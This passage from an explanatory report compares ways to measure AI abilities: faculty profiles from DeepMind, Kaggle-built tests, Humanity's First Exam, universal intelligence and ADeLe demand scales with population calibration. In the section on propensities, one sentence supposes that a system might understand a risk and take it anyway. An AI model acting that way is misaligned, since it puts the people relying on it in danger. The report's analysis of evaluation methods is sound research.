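But the limit also removes differences between superhuman abilities. Suppose a system is 50 standard deviations above people at mental arithmetic, 6 above at chess and 4 above at translation. All three become +3, so the index is 0, the score of a perfectly smooth system. Improving the system's chess from +6 to +20 would change neither its mean distance nor its index. Without the limit, the original three scores would give an index of about 21.

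Morris and colleagues hope the measure will warn of sudden gains in dangerous skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but the limit on distances would hide any gains beyond it. They concede that such a limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile, at about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations. They also mention a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values affect less. Developers could still show gains beyond the limit by publishing the original distances as well, provided the tests were hard enough to measure them.

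### Ten faculties and one sample of people

The March paper, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids the mismatched groups by giving every task to the same kind of sample. It divides thinking into ten "faculties" drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The last two in the table combine several of the others.

| Faculty | An example of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Telling apart two people speaking at once |
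| Generation | Producing speech, text or mouse movements |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions while noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion from given facts |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, and changing approach when necessary |
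| Problem solving | Finding an effective solution in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting a social situation and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties differs from the AGI score's ten domains, which include speed but not social cognition or metacognition. They also don't combine the faculty scores into a total.

The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, range from easy to very hard for people, and vary in format, since a system may do well only because a particular format suits it. Testers should keep the tasks private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

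In the second stage, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers then work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentiles make up the system's profile. They don't require human scores to follow a bell curve, but they can't measure how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

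Burnell and colleagues want each percentile to come with a measure of uncertainty. The tasks may be poor or too similar, they may not isolate the intended faculty, and a system may give different answers to the same question. A small human sample also adds uncertainty. With 100 people, a system at the 60th percentile would have a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70, so testers could barely tell whether it was above the median. With 1,000 people, the interval would narrow to about 57 to 63.

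The paper shows profiles of three hypothetical systems. One is below the human median on some faculties, another is above it on all ten, and the third is at or beyond the top of the human range on every faculty.

Half of all people score above the median on any one faculty, but fewer score above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten. The second hypothetical system is therefore better rounded than the typical adult.

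### Waiting for the weakest ability

Both DeepMind papers give particular weight to a system's weakest abilities. Morris and colleagues describe the level of general ability as a "floor" from which stronger skills rise like spikes. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some things most people can do.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, warns that by the time a very jagged system matches people at its worst task (its floor), it will be far beyond them at most others. Someone who waits for that point out of caution would miss most of the change.

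He illustrates the economics with a hypothetical three-step job in which every step has to go right. A person succeeds at each step 80% of the time, while an AI system's success rates on the three steps are 99%, 95% and 30%.

| Who does the work | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 51% |
| AI | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 28% |
| AI for the first two steps, person for the third | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 75% |

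The AI is worse than the person at the job as a whole, but it is very useful to an employer who can split the work up cheaply. Coey notes that many jobs are too messy to split this way, and that the AI's weakest ability matters more where a single failure could be catastrophic. An employer can use a profile to find the steps worth handing over, while a user who can't risk such a failure can use it to find a weakness that rules the system out.

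### From hypothetical profiles to real tests

Burnell and colleagues could not fill in a real profile because good private tests did not exist for several faculties. The day after the paper's date, Google DeepMind and the data science website Kaggle opened a competition to create some. Burnell and colleagues chose the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to build tests and try them on leading models, and the prizes totaled $200,000.

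zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a test that won a prize for executive functions. In its farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will gather them automatically. The goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, and kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

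A test like this can expose a weakness that an exam would miss. But only five people tried the battle games, the harder half of Turn Bench, and all of them found the games trivial. Their wins show that people can play the games, but a percentile would require scores from a representative sample.

There are also doubts about the quality of some entries. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won a grand prize, and that online commenters accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. The article is an opinion piece that does not name the second entry, so the accusation is weak evidence, but it does show why Burnell and colleagues wanted independent audits. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) describes another Kaggle test, which compares models' confidence with their accuracy, as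 "not a validated metacognition scale".

In November 2026 Google researchers, including Burnell, published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which measures real models on easy tasks. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions whose makers rejected any that leading models could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The Google researchers instead wrote 544 prompts that people should find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

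The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four close variants. The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Chance would produce most of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all four variants right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The weakness still matters, because a user who asks hundreds of easy questions will run into it repeatedly.

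Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A profile should provide this kind of detail, but the exam covers 20 groups of elementary tasks rather than the ten faculties, and its main results are success rates rather than human percentiles. Neither the exam nor the competition has produced the full profile that the March paper proposed.

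### What lies outside the profile

Even a complete profile would leave out several things a user needs to know, including speed. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. It can still determine whether a system is useful, since one that takes six hours to fix a fault may be worth much less than one that takes a minute.

The profiles also exclude propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A system might understand a risk and take it anyway. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore differ greatly in how safe they are, and evaluators would need to test separately how they handle risk and whether they act on human values.

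Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, although the OECD gives it a scale. They doubt that testers could isolate it or judge it objectively, so they test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing a wide variety of ideas.

Finally, they call it critical to test a system on the actual work before using it, and cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples. A faculty profile might help explain why a system failed at a project, but nobody has yet shown how well the ten percentiles predict success at real work. As another check, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the strengths and weaknesses its users notice. A large difference might mean that users don't know how to get good results from the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble what people use it for.

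### Are human faculties the right divisions?

A machine's abilities may not divide the way people's do, an objection that applies to the ten faculties as well as to the AGI score's ten domains. zxsimon, who won a prize in the competition, finds it odd to describe language models as having cognitive abilities, because their resemblance to people breaks down once we look at how each works. Morris and colleagues, who include Burnell, warn of an "anthropomorphization trap" in which testers look only for human-like strengths and overlook skills that people lack.

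A battle game in Turn Bench illustrates the practical difficulty. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn, but kept testing worse ones until the rules changed and the discovery was useless. It then failed to look for a new one. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory and inflexibility. In the March paper's terms, the same defeat could count against memory or executive functions, and the result alone doesn't show which weakness caused it. The cause may also be something with no name in human psychology.

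Burnell and colleagues reply that they describe what a system must accomplish, not how it does so. For example, they ask how well a model retains information over time, not whether it has separate short-term and long-term memories like a person's. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have others that people lack. They have already added one such faculty to their list, text perception, because a language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

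As with the AGI score, this answer is good enough if the list serves only as a checklist of what people can do, but it is weaker for someone who wants to predict where a machine will fail. Decades of research link people's scores on mental tests to success in education and work, and no comparable evidence exists for machines. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish such links for machines, and call their taxonomy a starting point.

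Morris and colleagues consider two alternatives. A profile of practical skills, such as coding or writing, would be easier for a buyer to understand, but the list could become unmanageable. One European catalogue has about 14,000 skills, and the skills that matter at work change over time. A profile of the tasks people give to AI would be even more closely tied to its economic effects, but could show them only after they had begun. The ten faculties are fewer and more stable than skills or tasks, which makes them convenient for a profile even if they turn out to predict machine failures poorly.

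## Scales built on what a task demands

A percentile profile needs a sample of people, and it can't separate systems that outperform everyone in the sample. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure with no human reference at all. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any problem, such as a maze or a board game, in which a system acts, observes the result and collects rewards. Their formula is:

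intelligence of system π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. The formula defines a system's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, with simple environments counting more because each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

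Nobody can compute this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of these may never stop running, and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change how systems rank.

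Researchers can still approximate the measure with a limited set of environments, but the weights may then rank a simple program above a person who does better in most of them. Suppose there are only three environments, which take programs of 5, 10 and 20 bits to describe. Their weights are 1/32, 1/1,024 and about one in a million. A simple program that gets full marks in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.031. A person who gets 90% in the first and full marks in the other two scores 0.029.

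In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) gave people and a program the same test, built from simple artificial environments. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation. It scored close to the people, although it could not read a sentence or plan a journey. The environments gave people little chance to use language or anything they already knew, so the test did not measure most of what makes people more capable than such a program.

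### Rating questions on 18 scales

José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the 2011 experiment, also helped develop ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that starts from ordinary test questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much each question demands of 18 kinds of ability, knowledge or effort. They then estimate how much of each demand a model can handle.

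| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
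| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four statements might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

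The last two scales account for features that make a test look harder or easier than it is. A model may have seen a familiar question in training, so a right answer is weaker evidence of ability. An exercise of ten easy additions that must all be right is harder to pass than a single addition, but it needs no better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck.

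They took their questions from 20 benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics. After they removed questions that were faulty or hard to grade, 16,108 questions and 289,944 ratings remained. They then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the demand for that ability and fit a curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Doing this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

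Measuring a single demand is difficult because a question rarely tests only one thing. With six levels on each of 18 scales, covering every combination of demands would take about 100 trillion questions (6¹⁸). Zhou and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. For Llama's science score, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

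Unlike a percentage of correct answers, an ability score of this kind doesn't fall when a test includes more hard questions. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If someone copied the 699 hardest questions into the test 500 times, its percentage would fall below 40%. Its ability score would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. The score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a score based on factor analysis.

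But a model's ability score does depend on what else the questions demand. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in science knowledge and 3 in logical reasoning, and most of the level 4 science questions also need level 4 reasoning. On the report's standard curve with *a* at 1, the model has a 73% chance of knowing enough science and a 27% chance of reasoning well enough. If both are necessary and independent, it will get about 20% of those questions right, and its science ability will look far lower than it is. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mixed questions can distort the scores in this way. They would prefer questions that make only one demand, but such questions are hard to find.

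The scores of the strongest models also rely on an assumption, because the question set contains very few good questions at level 5 or above and the best models still answered many of those correctly. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and give it half the total weight, so an ability score above 5 depends heavily on a point that nobody measured. The most accurate model they tested, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and would need harder questions. The rubrics can be extended above level 5 without changing the lower levels, so the scale has no fixed ceiling, although the current question set does.

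### Comparing abilities with demands

In an example from the paper's preprint (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile can explain a failure on this question because the system's level is below the demand in the second ability.

| Ability | System's level | Question's demand | Difference |
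|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system should fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. With *a* at 1, the success curve gives it about a 12% chance of meeting that demand. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't help with the second. Comparing averages would instead predict success, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the question's mean demand is only 1.25.

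The profile also shows that raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would make almost no difference. Raising the second from 2 to 4, or lowering the demand on it from 4 to 2, would give the system an even chance of meeting that demand.

The published paper applies the same reasoning to a real model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's ability level is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming concepts. A typical school arithmetic question from GSM8K demands levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The model's results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning range from excellent to poor.

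| Benchmark | Correct answers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much science knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at levels 4 and 5 |

The model reasons well on tasks with demands up to about level 4 and poorly beyond that. The first and last results are therefore compatible, even though someone could cite the first to show that the model can reason and the last to show that it can't. GPQA is hard for the model for another reason, so its GPQA score is weaker evidence about its reasoning.

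Among the 15 models, the larger ones had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length did better at mathematics and logic, as one would expect, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Even a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

### Predicting success on new questions

Predicting a result is harder than explaining it afterwards, so Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and it uses a question's demand ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared this approach with a predictor based on the words in the question and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained to predict the result from the question's text.

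One can score a predictor by the probability that it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than a question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings scored 0.84, about the same as the trained Llama. When Zhou and colleagues kept whole tasks out of the training data, the demand ratings scored 0.81, the trained Llama 0.79 and the word-based predictor 0.74. With whole benchmarks kept out, the demand ratings fell to 0.75 and the other two fell much further. The estimated chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of only one percentage point for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks.

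These are good results for a method whose inputs a person can understand. A company could use it to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it, or to an employee when every model is likely to fail. But a score of 0.75 means the predictor ranks one pair in four wrongly, and it beat the trained Llama on new tasks by only 0.02.

The predictions also provide only limited support for the ability profiles, because the random forest uses the demand ratings and the model's past results but not its 18 ability scores. Some of the forest's accuracy comes from how unusual, long or guessable a question is, rather than from the abilities it requires. The experiment shows that the demand ratings contain useful information about difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that 4.3 is the right score for Llama's science knowledge.

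### What existing benchmarks demand

Researchers can also use the ratings to check a benchmark's construct validity. Zhou and colleagues expect a benchmark to cover a range of levels of the ability it claims to test, with a mean demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They also expect its mean demand for everything else to be below 2, so that failures have a clear cause. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. According to the paper's table, only five covered a suitable range of even one ability they claimed to measure.

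Questions from a civil service exam are meant to test logical reasoning, but they vary more in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they require. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measures whether a model can find the right details in a long patient record. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about the order of events, but it covers everyday knowledge best.

These verdicts depend on thresholds that Zhou and colleagues chose. An easy arithmetic test with a mean demand of 1 would fail the first condition, yet it would still test arithmetic. The second condition suits a test of a single ability but not a test of realistic work. A legal research task should require reading, reasoning and knowledge of the law, because the job requires all three. For such a test, the demand ratings are more useful for describing what it requires than for deciding whether it passes.

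### How reliable the ratings are

All of this depends on GPT-4o rating the questions sensibly. To check, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions for each scale, 900 in total, and had three people rate each one. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what random ratings would produce, and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. The raters then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the final ratings averaged 0.86, and the lowest for any scale was 0.75.

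On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical disagreement of roughly one level. That error is small if the levels only put questions in a rough order. It matters much more if reaching each level is about ten times as rare as reaching the one below, as Zhou and colleagues intend.

The five raters were also authors of the paper, so they knew the purpose of the rubrics better than outsiders would. Even so, they misread some terms, lacked the expertise to judge some of the hardest questions, and disagreed about what counts as everyday knowledge in different cultures. Rating 50 questions on one scale took them 30 to 60 minutes, and they blamed tiredness for some inconsistent ratings.

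The choice of AI rater does not matter very much, provided it is a strong model. DeepSeek-V3 reached an average agreement of 0.83 with the people's final ratings, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74 and gave worse predictions. GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to remove bad ones, helped to grade the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of the 15, with a score of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its other roles may have contributed to that, because Zhou and colleagues had dropped the questions on which two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer.

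### Linking the levels to the world's population

The only people who took part in the study were the authors who rated questions, so an ability of 4 doesn't show how a model compares with people in general. Zhou and colleagues did write the rubrics with people in mind. They based the knowledge levels roughly on elementary, middle and high school, followed by undergraduate and graduate study. They used education statistics to derive a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, and they extended this rule to the other scales without testing it.

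Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, tried to replace the rule with measurements. They wanted to avoid local comparison groups, such as the February candidates behind GPT-4's bar exam percentile, by using everyone in the world. Their level is:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

This is the same as saying that the share who succeed is 1/B^level. B is the base, the factor by which successes become rarer with each level. If B is 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. (Under the original rule of thumb, level 3 would be one in 100, so readers need to know which convention a result uses.)

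The result is a criterion-referenced scale with a human unit. Romero and colleagues compare it to horsepower, which began as a comparison with horses but can also express the power of a light bulb. Once the unit is fixed, the same scale could measure students, lawyers and AI systems, and a new benchmark would need only demand ratings, not a new group of test-takers.

To estimate B, Romero and colleagues collected questions that people had already answered in two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, a British health study and a reliability test for language models. One PISA question gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and asks how fast he walks. Of the 15-year-olds who took the test, 19% got it right. They gave language models the question, this success rate and a description of the students,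 and asked them to estimate what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

They then compared each question's estimated difficulty with its ADeLe level and fitted a straight line for each scale. A steeper line means a larger B. One person in B³ would succeed at level 3, and the last column of the table gives B³ for each scale.

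| Scale | B | Level 3 means about 1 person in |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 133 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 33 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

If these figures are right, a model at level 3 in both attention and knowledge would have a level of attention about 37 times as rare among people as its level of knowledge. A chart of the uncalibrated levels would show the two as equal, so the calibration could change which abilities look uneven.

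The figure of 37 is too high, however, because the formula assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, whereas the fitted lines imply that some people fail. On the scale Romero and colleagues use for the fit, 0 means that everyone succeeds, and each extra point makes success ten times rarer. The line for attention starts at 0.15 and rises by 1.24 per level, reaching 3.87 at level 3. The line for knowledge starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.71 per level, reaching 2.93. This difference of 0.94 makes success at level 3 about nine times as rare in attention as in knowledge.

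The base describes how quickly tasks get harder. The share of people who succeed also depends on where the fitted line starts. For spatial reasoning, the line starts so high that fewer than one person in 30 would succeed even at level 1, although B³ alone suggests that half the world could do a level 3 task.

### Testing the estimates

Nobody knows how the whole world would score on these questions, so Romero and colleagues tested the language models on a smaller problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or pupils from one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The natural baseline is the uncorrected subgroup rate, which a researcher would otherwise use as the estimate.

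| | ICAR reasoning questions | TIMSS school questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, five language models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |
| Average error, uncorrected subgroup rates | 6.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Correlation with the true rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with the true rates, uncorrected | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, every model reduced the average error, the best by more than half. On TIMSS, only two of the five models had a smaller error than the uncorrected rates, and all five had a lower correlation, so the adjustment made it harder to tell which questions were difficult. The comparison is slightly rough because the uncorrected figures are averages over separate groups, but the gap in correlation is large.

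The results for individual countries are more worrying for a world scale. The correlation was about 0.59 in one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02, no better than chance, in another cluster, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as a useful sign that accuracy declines with cultural distance from the models' training data. But it is a serious fault for the calibration, because a world estimate has to be right about countries that the training data represent poorly.

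The good ICAR result came from predicting how a full sample of volunteers did from how a subgroup did, which is much easier than predicting how everyone alive would do, including babies and people with dementia. Each subgroup was part of the full sample it was used to predict. The larger ICAR samples consisted mostly of young people, and about three quarters of the people in the original study lived in the United States. The five models disagreed on how much to adjust for the world population. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek's world estimates differed from the test-takers' results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok's by 34.

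Telling the higher levels apart takes far more precision than any of these tests demonstrated. One person in 133 is 0.75% of the population and one in 4,900 is 0.02%. The difference is less than a percentage point, while the best model's average error on ICAR was three points. Errors may well be smaller for questions that almost nobody can answer, but we can't tell that from an overall average.

Some of the fitted lines are also too flat to use for calibration. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, a higher ADeLe level barely lowered the estimated share of people who would succeed. For understanding other minds, the line sloped downwards, so questions with higher ratings seemed easier. That would make B less than 1, and the formula would then give a success rate above 100% at level 3. Romero and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4. For the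 flat lines, they suggest that the rubrics' upper levels are too easy and need harder questions. But the ratings may also miss what makes such questions hard for people, or the language models may have misjudged how many people worldwide would succeed.

### What real samples would fix

Testing people from many countries would separate these explanations. The sample would have to include adults who left school long ago and people with little schooling, not only pupils and online volunteers. Everyone would answer questions from the full range of each scale, in their own language. Researchers could then replace the language models' guesses with measured success rates and put a margin of error on each value of B. If the line for spatial reasoning became steep, the earlier estimates or the choice of questions would have been at fault, but if it stayed flat, the rubric would need rewriting.

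A plain random sample would work for the lower levels but not for the higher ones. To find about ten people who can do a task that one person in 133 can do, researchers would have to test about 1,330 people. For a task that one in 4,900 can do, they would have to test about 49,000. They could reduce the number by sampling more heavily from groups that are likely to succeed and then weighting the results by each group's share of the population. If everyone able to do the one-in-4,900 task belonged to an identifiable 1% of the population, testing 490 people from that group would find about ten.

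Even a much smaller study would help if it included countries where the language models did badly. Testing a few hundred people in each of several such countries could show whether questions with higher ratings are harder for them. In countries where they are not, changing the base B would not help, because it cannot correct ratings that put the questions in the wrong order.
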